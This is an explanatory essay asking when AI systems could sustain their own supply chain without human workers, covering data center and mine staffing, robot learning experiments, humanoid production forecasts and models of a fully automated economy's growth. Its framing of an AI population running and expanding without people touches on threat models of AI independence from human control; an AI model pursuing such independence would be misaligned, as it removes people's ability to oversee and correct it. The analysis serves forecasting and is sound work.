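In data centers, software finds most faults and people fix the hardware. Facebook said in 2013 that one technician could look after at least 20,000 servers. AI servers need more attention. The failure rates that Meta uses to plan its clusters imply about 63 repairs a day for 100,000 GPUs. If a technician can do five in a shift, about 18 technicians could keep up, not counting the people who look after cooling, power and security. Building a data center takes far more people. Some 6,000 were working on construction at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in 2025. An AI could do without most of the builders only if it maintained its existing data centers and did not have to keep expanding.

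Staffing varies more among power plants than among data centers. A US nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people, while a large gas plant may need only a few dozen. Many hydroelectric plants and solar farms have nobody on site most of the time, and operators monitor them from a distant control room. Someone still has to drive out when a breaker fails or a tree falls on the line.

Mining companies have used driverless trucks since at least 2008, when Codelco, Chile's state copper company, opened its Gabriela Mistral mine with them. Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks in Western Australia worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than an ordinary truck. In May 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng began using 100 electric driverless trucks at one coal mine in Inner Mongolia. A truck that runs day and night needs four or five drivers, so each driverless truck removes several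 jobs. But people still set explosives, change tires and repair the trucks, and most of the world's mines have no driverless trucks.

Machines do much of the physical work in all of these industries. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence in April that removing people would still cut output by 100% in every major sector of the economy. Some plants might run unattended for a while, but none could keep going indefinitely.

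### A person at every mine

Lee expects this pattern to continue. He thinks companies will automate 95 to 99% of a person's job with specialized machines, hire someone for the rest, and expand the whole system. A robot bolted to a factory floor might do nearly everything while a worker brings it boxes of parts. A self-driving truck might cross a continent by itself and then need someone to unload it. Building a machine for the last few tasks would often cost more than paying a person to do them.

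The remaining work would also be spread over many places. Someone would have to be on site at each one, as at Lee's mine in Chile, and one worker can't easily cover a hundred mines on different mountains. If problems can come up at any hour, each site needs someone on call for all 168 hours of the week, which takes more than four people working 40 hours each. A world with 100,000 such sites, counting mines, power stations, ports, fabs and data centers, would need more than 400,000 people just to keep one on duty at each, even if they had very little to do.

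Lee's requirement is also strict because every essential job has to be automated. Suppose AI production has 100 essential links and each has a 99% chance of being able to run without people by some date. If the chances are independent, there is a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) that all 100 can run without people. With 500 links, the chance falls below 1%.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the leftover jobs, which counts against the assumption of independence. A robot that can learn to replace a pump in a mine can probably learn to replace one in a fab. The links would then succeed or fail together, and the chance that all of them could run without people would be much closer to the 99% for each one. Lee replies, in part, that nobody knows how long the last stretch of automation takes. He recalls that ten years ago, when Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases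 correctly, people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but when it would get there proved very hard to predict.

A mine would still need a human operator, but that person could steer a robot there from another country, which weakens part of the argument about location. An AI that planned ahead could also buy from fewer, larger mines, or replace copper with aluminum where that would work. These changes would reduce the number of people needed, but not to zero.

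### One task in twenty

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from a similar assumption, that people must still do one task in 20, but is more optimistic about growth. If machines take over the other 19 tasks and the workers who did them move to the remaining one, 20 times as many people will be doing it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labor. Binder thinks people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then.

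The economists Jones and Tonetti make a more general version of this argument, using a model with "weak links" in which every task is essential. Even if machines did an infinite amount of some tasks, total output would stay finite because the other tasks would limit it.

In a simple model of this kind, let *s* be the share of tasks that people must do, and let σ measure how easily doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and when it is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Suppose all tasks count equally, people did all of them at first, and machines can now do unlimited amounts of the rest. If the same workforce spreads over the remaining tasks, output can rise to at most *s*<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup> times its original level.

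| Share of tasks people must do | Most output can grow, σ = 0 | Most output can grow, σ = 0.5 | Output with no people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times | 0 |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 0 |

Binder's twentyfold figure is cautious because it assumes that tasks can't replace one another at all. Reducing the share of tasks that people do from 5% to 1% raises the limit a great deal. But if nobody is left, output is zero in both rows, and it would be zero even if only one task in a million needed a person.

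Binder and Lee can therefore both be right, as the example of mining shows. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its cost would do little to slow growth. An economy could pay several times as much for copper, including high wages for a few people at the mine in Chile, and still expand quickly. But no AI could keep making transformers and motors if the metal supply stopped altogether.

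Growth doesn't require robots to do the manual work at first. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that workers following instructions from AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. An economy that grew this way would still stop if its workers disappeared.

Binder's argument assumes that workers can move to where the remaining tasks are. A redundant accountant in London can't start repairing etching machines in Taiwan next week, and if the last 5% of tasks need rare skills, the shortage could begin long before output grows 20-fold. AI instructions through an earpiece would make retraining much faster, but workers would still have to relocate.

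### How the same facts give different dates

Suppose that machines can do 95% of the tasks in AI's supply chain by 2035, and that output then doubles every year, which is roughly Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy. A twentyfold increase takes a little over four years, so labor would run short in 2039. If Binder is right that engineers will have automated the last tasks by then, AI could be self-sufficient by about 2040. Someone who shares Lee's experience of robotics might agree about what machines can do in 2035 and how useful they are, but expect the remaining 5% of tasks to take another 30 years, which would delay self-sufficiency until 2065.

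Economic incentives could push the date in either direction. While millions of people are leaving jobs that machines have taken over, labor for the remaining tasks may be cheap, and companies would have little reason to pay to automate those tasks. Once the displaced workers have all found new jobs, the remaining human tasks would limit growth in the rest of the economy, and anyone who could automate them would make very large profits. In a fast-growing economy, companies might therefore keep people in these jobs for years and then replace them quickly. However, some of the jobs might be so small and scattered that automating each one would never be worthwhile, even if the work was worth a lot in total.

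This also makes Cotra's number harder to interpret. If AI's supply chain produced 20 times as many chips with one twentieth of the labor per chip, it would employ exactly as many people as before. Its workforce could stay in the tens of millions even as machines took over nearly all the work. TSMC's workforce has even grown recently, though much more slowly than its revenue. To see whether AI was getting closer to self-sufficiency, someone would also have to track the smallest workforce that could keep a fixed number of AIs running, and the jobs that no machine had yet done without help.

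## Whether robots could do the physical work, and in what numbers

Many of the jobs people still do in AI's supply chain are manual, such as swapping a failed server tray, relining an etching chamber or changing a truck tire at a mine. Cotra thinks robots do so little of this work mainly because they are poorly controlled, which better AI could fix in existing machines. If so, a software update could make every robot in service more useful. Lee thinks the machines themselves aren't good enough, in which case someone has to design better robots and then build them in large numbers.

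### Learning from demonstrations and practice

Most new robot models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Training usually starts with a person steering the robot remotely through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. The model then learns to predict the operator's next movement, which is called imitation learning. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movement.

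A robot that only imitates human operators has trouble recovering from mistakes. A small error puts it in a position that no operator recorded, so its next movement is probably worse, and the errors compound. It also can't become much better than its operators, who tend to be slow and clumsy with remote controls.

Reinforcement learning lets a robot learn by practicing, and in *π\*0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence describe one way to do this. The robot attempts a task, and people record whether it succeeded and sometimes take over to correct it. The robot loses one point for every step and many points for failing. A second model, the value function, learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. If it expects 100 more steps, the estimated value is −100. The advantage of a stretch of movement is the points scored during it, plus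 the estimated value afterward, minus the estimated value before. If the value function expects 100 more steps, and ten steps later it expects 70, the advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, which means the robot is now expected to finish 20 steps sooner than first estimated.

The engineers label a movement positive if its advantage passes a threshold and negative if it doesn't, except that they label every human correction positive. The robot's model trains on both kinds of movement, together with their labels. When the robot is used for work, the engineers give the model the positive label, and it produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

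Amin and colleagues tested a robot with two arms and simple grippers. It had 200 seconds to make a double espresso or to fold a T-shirt or pair of shorts, and 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on most tasks, though less often with button-up shirts. For espresso and the harder laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. They also had a robot make espresso for 13 hours and had one fold laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. People still had to judge the attempts, make corrections and reset the scene.

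Later results with similar methods vary widely by task. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) reports near-perfect success at packing boxes, making espresso and folding laundry. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), practice raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, but the robot still failed slightly more than half the time at one of them, the standard Push-T test.

Even the best of these rates would be a problem in a plant without people. A robot that does 200 tasks a day and succeeds 97% of the time fails six times a day, and some of those failures leave a spill or a jammed machine. Another robot would have to detect the spill or jam and clear it.

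### General AI models at the controls

Robot models that learn mainly from demonstrations often lack knowledge that the demonstrations didn't cover. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, put an eggplant on a plate in four of five trials, but failed all five when asked for an ingredient of ratatouille instead. The robot succeeded in all five trials when a general AI model directed it.

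In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple let general AI models control a robot directly, without any robot training. The AI examines the camera images, writes a short program that moves the gripper, checks the result and chooses the next step. The engineers compared this method with two specialized robot models on 12 real tasks, with nine trials of each.

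| Controller | Successes in 108 trials | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, a general model | 104 | 280 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action, a robot model | 49 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5, a robot model | 30 | 62 seconds |

The comparison somewhat favored the general model, because it could restart the arm after a collision, whereas a collision that stopped the arm ended the trial for the other two. Without restarts, it still succeeded in 94 trials, far more than the others. It also found ways around the limits of its gripper. When a book lay flat on a table, it pushed the book to the edge to grip it. When a mustard bottle was out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle toward itself.

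The best evidence for Cotra's view comes from the simulated tests, in which Bagherieh and colleagues ran the same robot and software with different AIs. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 35.2% of the time, and Opus 5.5 82.8%. On a different set of 42 two-armed tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 26.4% of the time at first. The engineers then let it practice each task up to 48 times and keep notes and code for later attempts, and its success rate rose to 84.1%. They ran the practice five times per task and tested the best run. Cotra expects AIs to learn unfamiliar jobs in roughly this way.

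The main weakness is speed. Of the 280 seconds, the AI spent 211 thinking while the robot stood still. It also couldn't change a movement once it had begun, and almost nothing in the test scenes moved by itself. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, reports that on difficult routes in one simulated test, eight AI models reached their goals safely 19.8% of the time when the simulation paused while they thought, but 0.7% of the time when it kept running. The survey also lists three broad tests, covering varied tasks or active exploration, on which the best general models succeeded only 17 to 23% of the time.

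Slowness would matter less for some work in AI's supply chain than for other work. A server tray being replaced is already out of service, so taking four more minutes does little harm. But a leaking chemical line or a truck sliding on a wet mine road could cause damage before the AI finished thinking.

### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has been building humanlike robots since the 1990s, doubts that better AI will be enough for robots to do the physical work. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that companies are training robots on the wrong data, because human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record and remote operation barely records. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven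 seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also argues from the history of machine learning. Computers learned to handle speech, images and text from huge amounts of data, but in each case engineers already had good ways to record the signal and prepare it for a computer. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has developed comparable technology to record touch, store it and play it back. If the lack of touch data is the obstacle, more video won't remove it, because video doesn't record touch.

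In September 2025 Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. In March of that year Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both have a commercial interest in being right, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

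Binder answers this kind of argument with examples of people doing skilled work through crude machines. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. Surgeons operate through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. In each case the human brain makes up for a crude tool, so an AI with comparable control should be able to do the same.

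Surgery is a better example of work done with little sense of touch than split hooks or early manipulators. For many years the most widely used surgical robots gave surgeons almost no sense of touch, and surgeons learned to judge by eye how hard they were pulling. A split hook's cable, by contrast, passes some of the force back to the wearer's shoulder, and many early manipulators had mechanical linkages that let operators feel resistance. Touch evidently helps a great deal, but a skilled controller can do some delicate work without it.

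The results from Physical Intelligence and Apple also count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, since both robots used cameras and simple grippers with no fingertip sensors. But Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts without a sense of touch or much force at the wrist. Holson proposed harder tests that an eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Putting cubes in a bowl is much easier than either. Much of the work in a fab is probably closer to Holson's tests. For example, a technician reaching behind a panel to fit a seal has to feel whether it has gone in straight.

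The Apple simulations suggest that the robot's body becomes the larger problem once the AI controls it well enough. The most successful AI, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, failed 173 of 1,200 trials. In 77 of those failures, the object was too wide, too heavy or too awkwardly shaped for a normal two-finger grip. A smarter AI sometimes found a way around this, but a better gripper would have made most of these tasks easy.

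Engineers can also change the work to suit robot hands. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs. In many cases, Binder would replace the hand with a tool mounted directly on the arm. Both ideas are sensible for new equipment. But an AI that inherited today's fabs would have to service thousands of existing machines, whose screws and hoses were placed for human fingers, until it could replace them.

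### How long a robot works between repairs

Lee's second objection is about energy, reliability and the cost of repair. Lee imagines a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. A person, with food and rest, can work for 10 to 30 years. A cut finger also heals by itself, and engineers don't know how to make steel and plastic do the same.

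Battery life seems the least serious obstacle. A robot that works for two hours and then charges for one would still work 16 hours a day, twice as long as a person's eight-hour shift.

Breakdowns are harder to assess because companies seldom publish the average number of working hours between them. Even a robot that broke down every 4.3 hours on average would have about a 5% chance of completing the 13-hour espresso run. Figure, a US humanoid maker, said in late 2025 that its robots had worked more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It named the forearm as the part that failed most often but didn't give a failure rate. Makers of ordinary industrial arms commonly quote tens of thousands of hours between failures, but those arms are bolted down and usually have a simple gripper. According to Brooks, nobody has yet built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for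 industrial use.

Walking robots can also damage themselves by falling. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot because it may fall on them. In a factory without people, a fall would injure no one, but the robot would still need repairs.

If the robots in a self-repairing fleet work *m* hours between failures and each repair takes *r* hours of robot labor, the fleet spends a share *r*/*m* of its working time on repairs. If each repair takes eight hours and the robots break down weekly, after 112 hours of work, that share is 7%, which is tolerable. If they fail after every 20 hours of work, it is 40%. If they fail after fewer than eight, the fleet can't keep up with its own repairs even if it does no other work. These figures exclude the labor of making spare parts.

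A robot could be profitable well before it was this durable. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. This calculation ignores maintenance and assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At a quarter of human speed, it would need 4,000 hours. Companies might therefore buy large numbers of robots that last only a year or two, as long as people could repair them and build replacements.

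### How fast factories could make them

Denain and Rivière wrote the most detailed study of robot production for Epoch AI, a research group, in April 2026. They began with output in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
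| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or publicity.

They then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work and demand for them became almost unlimited. For comparison, they looked at wars, when governments wanted far more of a product than factories were making. In the table, a growth factor of 1.25 means output rose by 25% a year.

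| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

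In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the annual growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. They apply this increase to a surge in demand for humanoid robots at the end of 2027, by which time they assume output has reached 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to doubling every nine months. Three years of growth at the wartime rate would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

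Wartime manufacturing may understate or overstate how fast robot production could grow. A robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to investors than a tank, but governments at war can order car factories to make something else.

They based their lower final estimates on what a robot factory needs. In China, builders could probably finish one in six to nine months if cost didn't matter, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000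 to 120,000.

Parts are a tighter limit, and the tightest is the reducer, a precision gear that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The design that Denain and Rivière use needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if every reducer went into one. Robots with elaborate hands could need three times as many reducers or more, so better dexterity would mean fewer robots. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometers, not nanometers. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times.

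Taking factories and parts together, they find that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable after such a surge. They call 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures assume human labor and leave out robots building robots, which could speed up production later.

Growth in 2026 has been close to the earlier trend. Counts differ widely, partly because companies disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Shipment figures for the first half of the year range from 19,100 worldwide, in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), to more than 40,000 from China alone, in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Counterpoint's series is the most useful for comparison because its 2025 figure, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000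 Units in 2025*, matches Epoch AI's starting figure. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's latest counts of more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year.

If the fourth quarter is like the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000 robots, which implies that output is doubling about every seven months. Denain and Rivière's assumption of 200,000 a year for the end of 2027 looks realistic, because output would now have to double only about every ten months to reach it.

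The surge in demand hasn't started, though. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. Market analysts who don't assume a surge expect much lower numbers by the end of the decade. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts about 510,000 humanoids a year in 2030, close to the limit set by today's supply of reducers. Another firm, Omdia, forecasts that shipments could pass 1 million a year by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026).

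### How many would be at work

Self-sufficiency depends more on how many robots are working at any one time than on how many are built each year. If production is steady, the number working equals the number built per year times their average working life in years.

| Robots made each year | At work if each lasts 1 year | At work if each lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
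| 3 million | 3 million | 15 million |
| 10 million | 10 million | 50 million |

Making a factory's robots last five years instead of one would therefore add as many working robots as building four more factories like it, though the full gain would take five years to appear. While output is growing quickly, most robots are new, so durability makes less difference. If output had doubled every year until it reached 3 million a year, a five-year working life would give about 5.8 million working robots, compared with 15 million if output had been constant at 3 million a year.

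AI's workforce, as counted in the previous section, is about 10 million people. At 40 hours each, they work 400 million hours a week. A robot that works 16 hours a day provides 112 hours a week, so replacing them all would take about 3.6 million robots working at human speed, or about 14 million working at a quarter of that speed. Producing 3 million robots a year could sustain a fleet of 14 million if each robot lasted five years, but not if each lasted one. The estimate is rough, since many of the 10 million people work at desks and could be replaced without robots, while the count left out most of manufacturing.

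Lee has in mind a hundred million robots or more. If each robot lasted five years, replacing them would take at least 20 million new ones a year, more than Denain and Rivière expect by 2030.

Robots that last longer also need spare parts, such as a replacement for Lee's worn-out elbow motor, and a fleet of millions would need its own parts industry. The world makes about 17 million precision reducers a year. If 15 million robots each needed one replacement a year, only about 2 million reducers would be left for new robots.

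### Why Lee would watch humanoid sales

Lee expects companies to keep pairing specialized machines with people, partly because a robot bolted to the floor costs less than a humanoid, lasts longer and is easier to repair. Sales of such machines could grow for decades while the sites that use them still need some people.

Factories have reason to buy humanoids mainly for jobs that simpler machines don't already do well, and those jobs are what keep people in the supply chain. Lee therefore calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". If humanoid sales take off, even if the robots are mediocre, Lee would take that as a sign of being wrong about the timing. People will probably still be essential if few humanoids sell, even if robotics advances quickly.

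Total humanoid sales are a weak version of this signal, because they include robots that replace nobody in AI's supply chain, such as those performing in theme parks. Humanoid sales could also stay low while other machines took over the remaining jobs, if general AI models can run those machines cheaply. Binder expects an automated economy to run on arms, self-driving excavators and wheeled manipulators, and the machine that did so well in Apple's tests was a single arm. Cotra accepts that humanoids are special but would also track how much of the supply chain has been taken over by machines of any kind.

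Counterpoint expects logistics, manufacturing and car making to account for 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics together accounted for 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. If the 2027 share comes close to 72%, and the factories that bought humanoids order more, Lee's median of 50 years will be much harder to defend.

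## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Denain and Rivière did not include robots building more robots in their estimates. If robots did this, production could grow as fast as they could copy themselves.

A shortage of workers limits how fast today's economy can grow. A company that doubled its factories without hiring anyone would leave many idle. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900, according to Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, in which "explosive growth" means anything above 30% a year. Once robots and AI systems can replace every worker, factories can make the workforce too. Growth then depends on how long the existing machines, buildings and power plants take to produce a second set.

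### Directed workers, then robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note of May 2025, Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe this kind of growth in stages. At first people still do the physical work, but AI directs it. Later, robots do the work in factories that need no people. (A final, much more speculative stage involves microscopic machines.)

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains to get 12, then round down.

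| Change | Gain in output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Firms become better run | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More people do manual work | 2 times | Office workers switch jobs once AI does theirs |

The first two gains probably overlap, since some firms are more productive partly because they have better workers. The third seems high for the whole world, where manual workers already outnumber office workers. A bigger problem is that all three are about labor. Producing ten times as much steel takes more ore, electricity and furnaces as well as better steelworkers, and AI can't get ten times as much out of a furnace that already runs day and night. Someone would have to build most of the extra equipment first.

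Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the robot factories could double in about a year. The first compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If they had produced only new factories and machines, they would have needed about two years to match what they already had. Davidson and Hadshar think that running day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing human labor, and that better management by AI could cut the time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less. But the $5.4 trillion doesn't include the mines, railways and power plants that manufacturers depend on, which would also have to double.

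The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much, because it would work three times as many hours and, directed by AI, would perform as well as the best workers. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small charge for the factory that made the robot, because the maker spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, makers would have to keep building factories and recover the cost of each much sooner. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price.

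They trust the second method less, and neither is precise. The main text puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

### An economy with two industries

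A better estimate has to include everything that factories need, everything their suppliers need, and so on. John von Neumann worked out how to do this, and the calculation can be done by hand for an economy with two industries.

Suppose an economy has two industries, one that makes machines and one that makes energy. Each machine in a factory makes one new machine a year, using half a unit of energy. Each machine in a power plant makes half a unit of energy a year. One machine in ten wears out each year. If the economy starts with 100 machines, it grows fastest with 50 in each industry. The power plants then make 25 units of energy, which is what the factories need to make 50 machines. Ten machines wear out, so the economy gains 40 machines and grows by 40%.

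Any other division would slow growth. With 60 machines in the factories, the power plants would supply enough energy for only 40 new machines. With 40 in the factories, the factories could make only 40 new machines, and some energy would go unused. Either way, the net gain would be 30 machines instead of 40.

In general, let *k* be the number of machines that the whole economy needs in order to make one machine a year, and let *δ* be the share that wears out each year. If all new machines go back into production, the growth rate is

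*g* = 1/*k* − *δ*

Here *k* is 2, because making one new machine a year takes one machine in a factory and one in a power plant. With *δ* at 0.1, *g* is 0.4. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, rather than at the end of the year, the economy doubles in (ln 2)/*g* years, or about 1.7 years.

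### Binder's model of US industry

Damon Binder does the same calculation for 398 US industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first in a series of posts from 2026. The calculation has five steps.

1. **Inputs.** An input-output table shows how much of every other industry's product each industry uses up per dollar of its own output, such as the steel in a car. The US government surveys businesses every five years to compile these tables, and the latest set covers 2017.
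2. **Capital.** Other government tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has per dollar of yearly output, and what types they are. Binder adds roads, water systems and publicly owned power companies, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.
3. **Depreciation.** Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value each year, and structures lose 2 to 4%. Some output has to replace what wears out.
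4. **Labor.** Binder replaces each industry's workers with robots and computing, which come from two additional industries with inputs and capital of their own.
5. **Growth.** A computer finds the mix of industries that can expand fastest with nothing left over and nothing in short supply.

In symbols, let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output. The tables *A*, *D* and *B* give the inputs, replacements and capital needed per dollar of output. The fastest steady growth rate *g* satisfies

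*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The equation means that all output goes to inputs, replacements or new capital. Household consumption and exports would add two more terms, but Binder sets both to zero. In the two-industry economy, *A* contains the half unit of energy per machine, *B* contains the machines that each industry needs, and *D* is a tenth of *B*.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on how many hours plants run. With free labor, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year at current operating levels, 0.85 under what the Census Bureau calls emergency production, and 1.38 if no plant ever stops. In emergency production, plants run day and night but still stop for maintenance, as they might in wartime. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between emergency production and nonstop operation.

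### How costs lower the growth rate

The next table starts with free labor at the emergency level and adds one cost at a time.

| Cost added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labor) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in installing equipment and finishing buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
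| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

Because growth compounds during the year, a rate of 0.59 raises output by 80% in a year. Even the lowest rate, 0.32, raises it by 38%, which is above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

Robots and computing lower the growth rate only slightly because Binder assumes they are cheap. A $30,000 robot replaces about four workers, since it works nearly every hour of the year. A server costs $425,000, including its share of a data center, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude. In the original post, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, though Binder wrote in an August essay that even an increase that large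 would not significantly affect growth.

Metals are a small problem. Copper is the common metal most likely to run short, and Binder estimates that mining it would take 1.4 times as much capital per ton if the economy doubled and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. Aluminum could replace it in most wiring. Oil is more limited. Producers could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels. Doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion, and growing it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion.

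An economy that grew for long would therefore have to run mostly on other energy, and burning enough coal would do great damage to the climate. Using projected costs for 2030, and before accounting for delays, Binder gets a rate of 0.50 for an economy powered by nuclear plants and 0.45 for one powered by solar panels with four hours of batteries. The 0.70 in the table is therefore optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. If delays reduced the nuclear and solar rates by the same proportion, they would be about 0.4, with a doubling time of 21 months. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

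Delays between producing capital and using it lower the growth rate, because factories have to deliver today the machines that a larger economy will need later. In the two-industry economy, if every machine takes six months to install, the growth rate falls from 0.40 to 0.325. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average corresponds to a building that takes about a year to finish. A year is reasonable for most factories but short for a chip fab.

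The last row depends on how people value consumption now against more consumption later, which Binder models with a standard economic planner. The best growth rate is (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*, where *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future and *η* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. With *g* at 0.59, *ρ* at 0.1 and *η* at 1.5, the formula gives 0.33, which matches Binder's result apart from rounding. The August essay gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Halving 0.59 would give 28 months, so Binder seems to have left out some of the earlier costs.

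An AI population without people wouldn't have to feed or house anyone, so the rate of 0.59 is more relevant to self-sufficiency than 0.32.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries, which the US economy doesn't have. Moving to Binder's fastest-growing mix would raise machinery from 1.1% of output today to 17%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

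A poor mix of machines can slow the start in the two-industry economy. Suppose that 80 of its 100 machines are in power plants, because households use a lot of energy, and that nobody can move those machines to factories. The 20 machines in factories make 20 new ones in the first year, while 10 of the original 100 wear out, so the stock grows by only 10%. If nearly all the new machines go to factories, growth reaches 25% in the second year and 40% in the third. After two years the economy has 137 machines, while one that began with the best mix would have 196. In this example, the households' energy supply also falls to nothing by the third year, and maintaining it would slow the start further.

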